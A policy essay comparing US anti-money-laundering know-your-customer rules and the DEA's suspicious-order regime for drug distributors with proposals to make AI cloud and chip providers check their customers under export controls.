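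The case can support two opposite conclusions. FinCEN fined TD Bank in 2013 for missing a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. Between 2018 and 2023, the bank processed more than $300 million for another one. It filed no reports on that scheme until the police inquired in 2021, and even then it reported only about 1 percent of the suspicious activity. Examinations and a first fine did not make the bank comply. But a rule that depended on knowledge would have applied to the three networks and the employees who helped them, and mostly not to the executives who kept the budget flat.

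### Does the system catch criminals?

Banks and other institutions filed about 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996, 1.7 million in 2014 and 4.8 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The 2025 total works out to about 13,000 a day, and the institutions also filed 59,000 cash reports a day that year.

Investigators use banks' filings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed staff at the six agencies that use the database of filings most, and 72 percent had used it to assist with existing cases between 2015 and 2018, according to Judge and Kashyap. FinCEN found that 88.6 percent of the criminal cases the IRS opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one bank filing connected with the main suspect, though only 11.7 percent of cases had started from a filing. For the FBI, the share of active cases with such links ranged from 15 percent in international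 terrorism to 48 percent in a program against organized drug crime.

These figures are the share of cases that have reports, and the share of reports that help a case is much smaller. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the police followed up on a median of 4 percent of suspicious activity reports. FinCEN's own table for fiscal 2025 lists about 20,000 reports on subjects of FBI cases in five large programs, which is 0.4 percent of the year's total. Most reports probably never help anyone, but neither number is a fair measure of how many do, because a detective can read a report without calling the bank, other agencies have their own cases, and a report that nobody opened this year may matter years later.

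Estimates of what know-your-customer rules cost are rough. An annual survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, put worldwide spending on financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022. That total includes checks against sanctions lists and other work that banks would have to do even without those rules.

The best-known attack on the system comes from Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, whose subtitle asks whether it is the world's least effective policy experiment. Pol set about $3 billion that authorities intercept each year against an estimated $3 trillion in criminal income:

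$3 billion ÷ $3 trillion = 0.1 percent

He estimated that compliance cost more than $300 billion, over a hundred times the amount taken from criminals. He concluded that banks, taxpayers and ordinary citizens were penalized more heavily than criminal enterprises.

Pol acknowledges in the abstract that the data are poorly validated, and nobody really knows how much criminals earn. Judge and Kashyap cite a United Nations estimate that authorities capture 0.2 percent of illicit money and a Europol estimate of 1.1 percent. Europol's figure is eleven times Pol's, but even if it is right, criminals keep almost all of the money.

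A more serious criticism is that seizures are the wrong measure. If the rules worked perfectly, criminals would stop using banks and the police would seize nothing. Seizures also leave out drug dealers who go to prison because of bank records, and the sanctions that banks enforce with the same staff and software. When the IRS offered reduced penalties to taxpayers with secret foreign accounts, more than 100,000 people paid over $11 billion through that program and related ones. Fear of discovery must have played some part, although it is hard to say how much of that fear came from AML rules.

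Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, replied more mildly to an earlier study by Pol. RNZ (2018) reported that the group's New Zealand head said it was unrealistic to expect tougher rules to stop criminals outright, and that the changes had at least raised awareness of corruption. This is a weak defense, given that the system costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

Pol's figures are good evidence that AML rules take very little money from criminals, but they don't measure deterrence. The fees that professional launderers charge would be a better guide to deterrence, since rules that make laundering risky should make it expensive. Networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars through TD Bank for a few gift cards, which suggests that the risk was low at one large bank at least.

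### Too many reports and too few customers

A bank may be fined for failing to report a criminal, but it faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, because the safe harbor protects it and the customer never finds out. Banks therefore have a strong incentive to report when in doubt, a practice bankers call defensive filing. This makes work harder for the police, who have to search a database full of weak suspicions. The economist Előd Takáts compared it to crying wolf, since reporting every customer would give the police no more information than reporting none.

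It is uncertain how much of the growth in reports is defensive. Judge and Kashyap point out that fraud has increased, better software finds more of it, and more kinds of business now have to report.

Banks can also avoid risk by dropping customers, which is called de-risking. Suppose a small company that sends migrants' wages to Somalia pays its bank $6,000 a year in fees, and an analyst who earns $60 an hour spends two hours a week checking its transfers:

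2 × 52 × $60 = $6,240

The bank loses money on the account even without counting the risk of a fine, so it will probably close the account. It will then close the next such company's account without looking very hard at whether that company is honest. The GAO estimated in 2018 that 80 percent of banks along the southwest border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk. Charities that work in war zones and small foreign banks have had similar trouble.

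When a bank does this, the money keeps moving. Some of it goes through companies with weaker checks, or people carry it as cash in suitcases, and investigators see less of it. Judge and Kashyap describe a "trilemma" between effective rules, civil liberties and access to banking, though they think the present system is so wasteful that the government could improve it considerably before facing those tradeoffs.

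### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has been reducing the paperwork while directing the system toward its own priorities. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that they don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. Earlier guidance had encouraged banks to justify each such decision, so not filing now takes less work.

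An April 2026 proposal, described in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), would go further. It separates the design of an AML program from its operation. FinCEN would generally not take enforcement action against a bank with a properly designed program unless the bank had a "significant or systemic failure" in running it. Other regulators would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a serious action against a bank, and FinCEN's director would consider how useful the bank's information had been to the police. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Neither proposal was final as of late October.

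The proposal is a reasonable answer to defensive filing, since a bank that expects punishment for every missed transaction will report everything. It would hardly have protected TD Bank, whose failures were thoroughly systemic. The proposal is more doubtful for banks with a smaller but growing gap, because an examiner may have to wait until the gap becomes significant before acting. Enforcement has continued in the meantime. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, a record for a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

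The government has also abandoned a register that would have covered most American companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required companies to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* adds that the department will delete what Americans have already filed. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still report, and only on their foreign owners. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to restore the reporting requirement and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026).

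Banks must still ask companies who owns them. When Holm names himself and his sister as the owners, his bank must record and verify their identities, but it will have no federal register of American companies to check his answer against. The Treasury calls the reporting duty burdensome for millions of small businesses, which is fair, since most of them had nothing to hide. Its claim that ending the duty does not compromise national security is harder to accept, because launderers need shell companies, and setting one up in an American state is cheap.

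On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed changes to the checks banks make on who owns their corporate customers. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three. Banks would no longer have to collect the same owners' details each time a company opens another account, which would make permanent the relief FinCEN granted in February. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which the IRS issues to people who can't get a Social Security number, as a substitute. And the rule would confirm that banks may ask owners about their immigration status and right to work where other risk factors justify it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

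The first change removes a pointless task. The other two come from an executive order on immigration and finance. They are harder to justify as measures against laundering, because an owner's right to work played no part in the TD Bank case. WilmerHale advises banks to proceed carefully, because a later administration, Congress or a state may ask why they collected the information and whether they passed it on to help immigration enforcement.

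## Does the banking model fit AI computing power?

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out the fullest plan for making cloud providers check their customers as banks do. Egan and Heim wanted one scheme to cover both Chinese military users who rent chips they cannot buy and anyone, American or foreign, who trains a dangerous model. They later told BIS what a provider can measure without reading its customers' files.

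### The 2023 scheme

The duties would start when the total number of calculations a customer has bought reaches a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at about the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models, and revising it regularly. The provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

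The provider would have to:

- collect the customer's incorporation papers, tax number and lists of directors, and the birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner and key employee, then check them against public registers;
- ask what the compute is for, and who else will use it if the customer sublets;
- watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but seems to be training one;
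- report customers that fit an official "high-risk" profile, which might include companies on the Entity List, close ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or an order for far more compute than leading models need;
- keep records of whom it supplied and whom it refused.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could fine providers and order them to suspend or cut off a customer.

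American rules and proposals have included parts of the banking model. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required cloud vendors to verify customers' identities and beneficial owners and to report large training runs, but it covered only foreign customers, and it lapsed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argued for also covering American customers who train the largest models, but no federal rule does so. In January 2026, BIS made it a condition of licenses to sell H200s to China that the Chinese buyer check its own customers. The exporter must also submit a list of certain remote users.

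The November 2026 rule, § 744.24, sets a compute threshold and takes account of a customer's ultimate parent, but it doesn't require any checks, records or reports. It also restricts customers by country, which Heim and Egan had advised against in their comment to BIS. They wanted restrictions to start with companies on the Entity List, because a provider can quickly cut off anyone else if a danger appears, and a broad ban would push Chinese customers to other suppliers.

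### Six premises

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes the usual argument for copying the banks in one sentence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls customer checks for AI compute "a natural extension of its success in finance". Success is a generous word for a system that, on the available estimates, leaves criminals about 99 percent of their money. But the same rules might work better in a different industry. For that, six things would have to be true:

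1. A few companies handle most of the compute.
2. Knowing who a customer is says a lot about the risk.
3. Misuse leaves signs that a vendor can see.
4. The law defines a wrong for the vendor to report.
5. An authority can act on the reports.
6. Customers cannot easily go elsewhere.

The answers differ for companies that sell chips and companies that rent them out:

| | Bank | Chip seller | Cloud provider |
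|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the customer | Years of transactions | A sale, and perhaps repairs | Months or years of rental |
| What it can see | The amount, date and other party of each payment | The buyer, the price and the delivery address | The number of chips, hours, traffic and power, but not the purpose |
| What it can stop | The next payment | The next shipment or repair | The work itself, while it is running |
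| Must it look before it suspects anything? | Yes, under its AML program | Only in part, through license rules | No rule says how |
| Where it reports a suspicion | FinCEN, in secret and with legal protection | Nowhere, unless it chooses to tell BIS | Nowhere, and privacy law may forbid it |

### Are there only a few gatekeepers?

Banking is less concentrated than this premise suggests, since FinCEN sends its requests to nearly 14,000 institutions. Unlike cloud providers, banks need the government's permission to operate, which it can withdraw, and this is the main reason they make good gatekeepers.

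For the largest training runs, the premise holds. Egan and Heim listed Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples of the companies with the most advanced computing, and expected their scheme to affect only a small number of providers. The current threshold is much lower. At the $45,000 or so per chip that Megaspeed paid, enough chips to exceed it cost

334 × $45,000 ≈ $15 million

A company with that much money and a suitable building can become the kind of provider that § 744.24 is about.

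Supporters of the banking model could reply that the small operators all buy from a few server makers, who get most of their chips from Nvidia. A seller can make customer checks a condition of the sale, as the January 2026 license rule does. This works quite well for new chips but less well for secondhand ones, and it misses developers who own their clusters. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might have to monitor their own use and keep records of it. The government would then have a record, but companies do not monitor themselves reliably.

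### What does a customer's identity tell a vendor?

A bank learns little about risk from a customer's name and Social Security number. The name becomes useful later, if a detective finds it in a drug dealer's phone. Identity is much more useful for export control, because § 744.24 depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. A provider that has reliably identified the parent, and knows how many chips the customer has, knows nearly everything it needs to apply the rule.

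Knowing a customer's identity does almost nothing to prevent harm from dangerous models. The Ohio startup whose protein model helped a poisoner was a real company with real founders and would have passed every identity check in Egan and Heim's scheme.

The obvious difficulty with export controls is that the customers of most concern will lie. Egan and Heim expected help from the federal register of company owners, which was due to open in January 2024. FinCEN has since exempted American companies from it, so a Chinese firm can own a Delaware company and no federal register would link the two.

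However, a cloud provider can afford to investigate a large customer properly, which a bank usually can't. A year's rent for 334 B200s at $3 an hour is

334 × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $8.8 million

A provider could spend $20,000 on investigators in Singapore and the Cayman Islands, which would be less than a quarter of one percent of the contract's value. The cost of checking customers leads banks to drop remittance companies, but it would hardly matter here. A provider might still turn away an honest Singapore startup because most of its engineers are Chinese and a mistake could be expensive.

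### Can the vendor see misuse?

Money laundering consists of transactions, so a bank sees part of the crime itself. If a customer makes ten deposits of $9,600, each just under the $10,000 reporting threshold, the pattern is evidence. A cloud provider can often tell that a customer is training a model, but not whether the model will be used to plan deliveries or missile strikes. It has to rely mostly on how many chips the customer uses and for how long.

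A customer's total operations are only a rough guide to the size of its largest training run. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times what the final run needs. If a customer reaches 10²⁶ operations in total, its largest training run may have used only 2.5 × 10²⁵.

Customers can also split their orders to stay under a threshold, as Holm did with his cash. Egan and Heim thought this would be a minor problem because most customers would be either far below the threshold or far above it, and because training works best on one tightly connected cluster. They were right about the scale they had in mind. To spread the 48,000 H100s for a run of 10²⁶ operations over providers that each stay under § 744.24's limit, a developer would need

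48,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 64 providers

and its chips could not exchange data fast enough. But a Chinese company that wants 600 B200s needs only two providers.

A vendor can rarely see misuse, but § 744.24 rarely requires it to, because a customer's purpose matters under that rule only when the customer claims the exemption for recommender systems.

### Is there a wrong to report?

Holm's bank can report him without naming a crime, because the criminal code contains many that might apply. A cloud provider is in a similar position when it suspects that a Shenzhen company is hiding behind a Norwegian weather service. Supplying that company above the threshold without a license is unlawful, and the provider could state this in a report.

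No law defines a dangerous training run, so nothing comparable exists for dangerous models. Egan and Heim tried to get around this by having providers report customers who fit a profile, rather than suspected offenses. One of their suggested warning signs, a request for much more compute than leading models normally need, would probably apply to every leading developer every year or two, because the compute used in training was doubling every six to twelve months at the time. If providers filed these reports as suspicions, the government would soon stop reading them.

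Egan and Heim could answer that they wanted officials to know who was at the frontier, whether or not anyone had done wrong. This is a good reason to require a notice, but a notice differs from a suspicious activity report. Banks file these reports, but they also file cash reports, which imply no suspicion. A provider could similarly notify Commerce of every customer that crosses a high threshold. This would not imply that an ordinary developer had done anything suspicious, and the developer could file the notice itself.

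### Can anyone act on the reports?

BIS can subpoena records, refuse licenses, put a company on the Entity List and refer a case to prosecutors, so it could act on a report of a hidden Chinese customer. But § 744.24 doesn't require providers to send such reports. The new Commerce unit that Egan and Heim proposed does not exist, and they warned that its officials would know much less about the technology than the companies under their supervision. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) adds that the November rule leaves open how to measure whether enforcement works.

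The early history of the banking rules shows that reporting duties can fail without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports.

One of compute's two advantages over banking is a lower volume of reports. FinCEN's 2024 budget provided for about 350 employees, and institutions now file 4.8 million suspicious activity reports a year, or about 14,000 per employee. A small office could read and check every report about compute, even if it received a few hundred a year.

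The other advantage is time. Holm wires his money to Hong Kong the morning after he deposits it, while the bank has 30 days to report him. Training a large model takes months. If a provider reports a customer on the thirtieth day of a 90-day run, officials have two months to investigate while the provider can still stop the run. The advantage is smaller when a customer runs a finished model, because the chips are useful to the customer from the first day.

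If an American company lawfully trained a worrying model, officials could read the report and ask the company questions, but in most cases they could not order it to stop.

### Can customers go elsewhere?

Criminals can move money to countries where banks have weaker controls, and governments have spent decades trying to make that harder. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. It publishes 40 standards and names countries that fail to meet them, and banks then apply extra checks to customers from those countries. In addition, 166 national agencies share financial intelligence through the Egmont Group. AI compute has no equivalent of either body, although Egan and Heim proposed something similar.

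US export rules apply to an advanced chip in any country, which gives the United States a form of control over chips that it lacks over money. Heim and Egan feared that checks on American cloud companies would lead them to transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. Under § 744.24, such a transfer would not avoid the checks.

A Chinese customer can still give up American chips and rent Huawei's at home. Supporters of export controls can accept that, since the customer ends up with less or worse compute. But Egan and Heim's scheme was also meant to let the United States monitor how much compute Chinese companies use, and cut them off if necessary. A license requirement strict enough to keep Chinese companies away from American chips makes customer checks less informative, because the United States can't monitor customers who have left. The government therefore has to decide whether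 it cares more about keeping these companies off American chips or monitoring their use.

### How drug distributors must watch pharmacies

U.S. companies that sell opioid painkillers in bulk to pharmacies must monitor their customers, much as banks must. Like chip sellers, they deal in physical goods that some people may legally possess and others may not.

A distributor of controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under the regulation, which FindLaw reprints, it must also check that its buyers are registered, run a system for spotting suspicious orders, and report any it finds to the agency. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. Congress added the suspicious-order duty to the statute in 2018. The law sets no quantity limits, according to DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A*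 (2023). Distributors decide whether to set thresholds, and how high.

After reporting a suspicious order, the distributor can either refuse it or investigate, and ship the drugs if it finds that diversion is unlikely.

Masters Pharmaceutical, a wholesaler, paid $500,000 in 2009 to settle accusations that it had filled suspicious orders from internet pharmacies. It then built a program to catch such orders. The program held a pharmacy's latest order for a drug if its orders for that drug over 30 days exceeded the most it had ordered in any of the previous six months. An employee then had to call the pharmacy, verify its explanation independently, and get a list of everything it had dispensed in the past month.

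The program held orders as designed, but the D.C. Circuit's *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017) describes hundreds of held orders that employees neither reported nor properly investigated. They deleted some orders and reduced others until the program released them. One pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters even recorded the homes' names. Another was paying Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32, which suggested that somebody else was paying more. Employees noted that they were filling orders "with reservation" but did not tell the DEA.

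The agency revoked Masters' registration, and the court upheld the decision. An administrative judge had thought that Masters had to report only the orders it found likely to be diverted. The head of the agency disagreed because suspicion requires much less evidence than likelihood, and the court accepted this reasoning. Trimming an order did not remove the duty to report it, since a pharmacy's attempt to buy too much is the evidence that investigators need. The agency did not have to prove where the pills went, because the case rested on the missing reports.

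Distributors disliked the ruling. Hull (2018) wrote in *DEA Administrative Decisions* that it set significant new requirements while the industry was still asking the agency to clarify its regulation. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA’s manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing*, distributors now had to analyze what their pharmacies dispensed.

### Does a regime for goods fit chips better?

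The banking model fits chip sales, largely because it would require sellers to report orders they refuse. A server maker that turns away the reseller in Manila does not have to tell anyone, whereas a drug distributor would have to report such an order. If server makers had the same duty and the reseller tried a second one, BIS would soon have two reports about the same buyer.

The report would also require much less evidence than the EAR's "high probability" standard. A seller that failed to report a suspicion could lose its registration even if the servers never reached China.

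Drug regulators also see sales across the whole supply chain. Distributors report their sales of the most closely watched drugs to the DEA, which searches the data for outliers and collects reports of suspicious orders in a separate central database. A similar ledger for advanced chips would be easier to keep, because chips have serial numbers and, unlike pills, are not used up. If each server maker had reported its sales directly to BIS, officials would not have needed to rely on Nvidia's faulty count of Megaspeed's chips.

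The method Masters used to spot unusual orders would work poorly for chips, though. A pharmacy reorders every few weeks and builds up a history, but a data center may buy 2,000 chips once and nothing more for two years, so almost every order would look unusual. BIS could instead have sellers check every large order for a new site. The data center's power contract and tenant list would serve the same purpose as the pharmacy's dispensing list.

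The six-month history suits renting better than selling. A tenant uses chips every month, so a provider can easily notice when a weather company that has used 200 chips since spring suddenly wants 1,000. A cloud provider following either the banking or the drug regime would broadly do the same thing, which is to learn what is normal for the customer and ask about changes.

The drug regime's record is a reason to be cautious about it. Deaths from prescription painkillers more than quadrupled between 1999 and the *Masters* ruling, although the duty to report suspicious orders dates from the 1970s and the agency had the sales data. The agency first accused Masters in 2008 and again in 2013, and the courts did not resolve the case until 2017. If a case about chips took as long, the chips would be several generations old by the end.

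### Which parts carry over

Banking's **identification** rules need almost no change for customers that rent a lot of compute. Identifying these customers costs little compared with the contract, the law already depends on who they are, and they have the documents ready because their banks have asked for them. For customers below the threshold, a provider should need little more than a name, a means of payment and the country of the parent company.

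Cloud providers should ask about beneficial ownership differently than banks do. If five investors in Hangzhou each own 20 percent of a Singapore company, a bank would record none of them as owners because its cutoff is 25 percent. § 744.24 depends on where a company is headquartered rather than on its owners' nationality, so the form should ask who approves the budget and where the senior managers work. It could leave out most of the birthplaces and home addresses on Egan and Heim's list, which would mainly draw suspicion to people born in China. A customer that won't name its owners should not get more compute than the threshold allows, regardless of what the provider can prove about them.

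**Monitoring** carries over to how much compute customers use, but mostly not to what they use it for. No one adds up the quantities across providers. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information about customers, which American antitrust law may restrict because the providers compete. They thought the problem was solvable, since the antitrust agencies have accepted the sharing of information about cyberattacks. Heim and Egan also proposed a simpler approach, in which providers would tell Commerce every six months how much compute they supply to each region. One-way reports to the government raise fewer antitrust concerns. If the reports named customers with Chinese parents, Commerce could spot a company that rents 300 chips from one provider in Norway and 300 from another in South Korea, which neither provider could do alone.

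**Confidential reporting**, as banks practice it, would also work for suspected evasion. Secrecy matters at least as much here as in banking, because a tenant that learns of a report can move its model to another provider within hours. Confidential reporting would not work for dangerous models, because there is no offense to report. Routine notice of very large training runs would work instead, combined with a duty to act on specific warnings such as the letter in the Ohio case.

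The safe harbor needs rethinking because cloud providers have the opposite incentive from banks. Banks file too many reports because reporting an innocent retail customer costs them nothing. A cloud provider will hesitate to report an $8.8 million customer even with full legal protection, so a law that merely permits reports, as the proposed Cloud Security Act would, probably won't produce many. The law should combine protection with a duty to report. A second kind of safe harbor would protect a vendor that follows a set procedure but is still deceived. It has no close parallel in banking, but there is demand for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its January 2025 foundry rule in response to public requests for more due diligence procedures. This protection should cover only checks that a dishonest customer can't easily fake, and it should end when the vendor learns something new.

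**Program liability**, under which a bank breaks the law by running a poor compliance program even if all its customers are honest, would change the most. A provider now benefits under § 744.24 from not asking questions, and program liability would remove that benefit. But someone has to inspect the programs, and BIS has no staff of examiners to visit cloud companies the way bank examiners visit banks. Congress could require large providers to register, as drug distributors do, and to pay for the inspections. For foreign operators, BIS could write the same duties into the licenses for their chips and refuse more chips to operators that neglect those duties. An examiner could check whether a provider traces ownership, adds up chips and answers warnings, but not whether it would recognize a dangerous model, because nobody can yet say what to look for.
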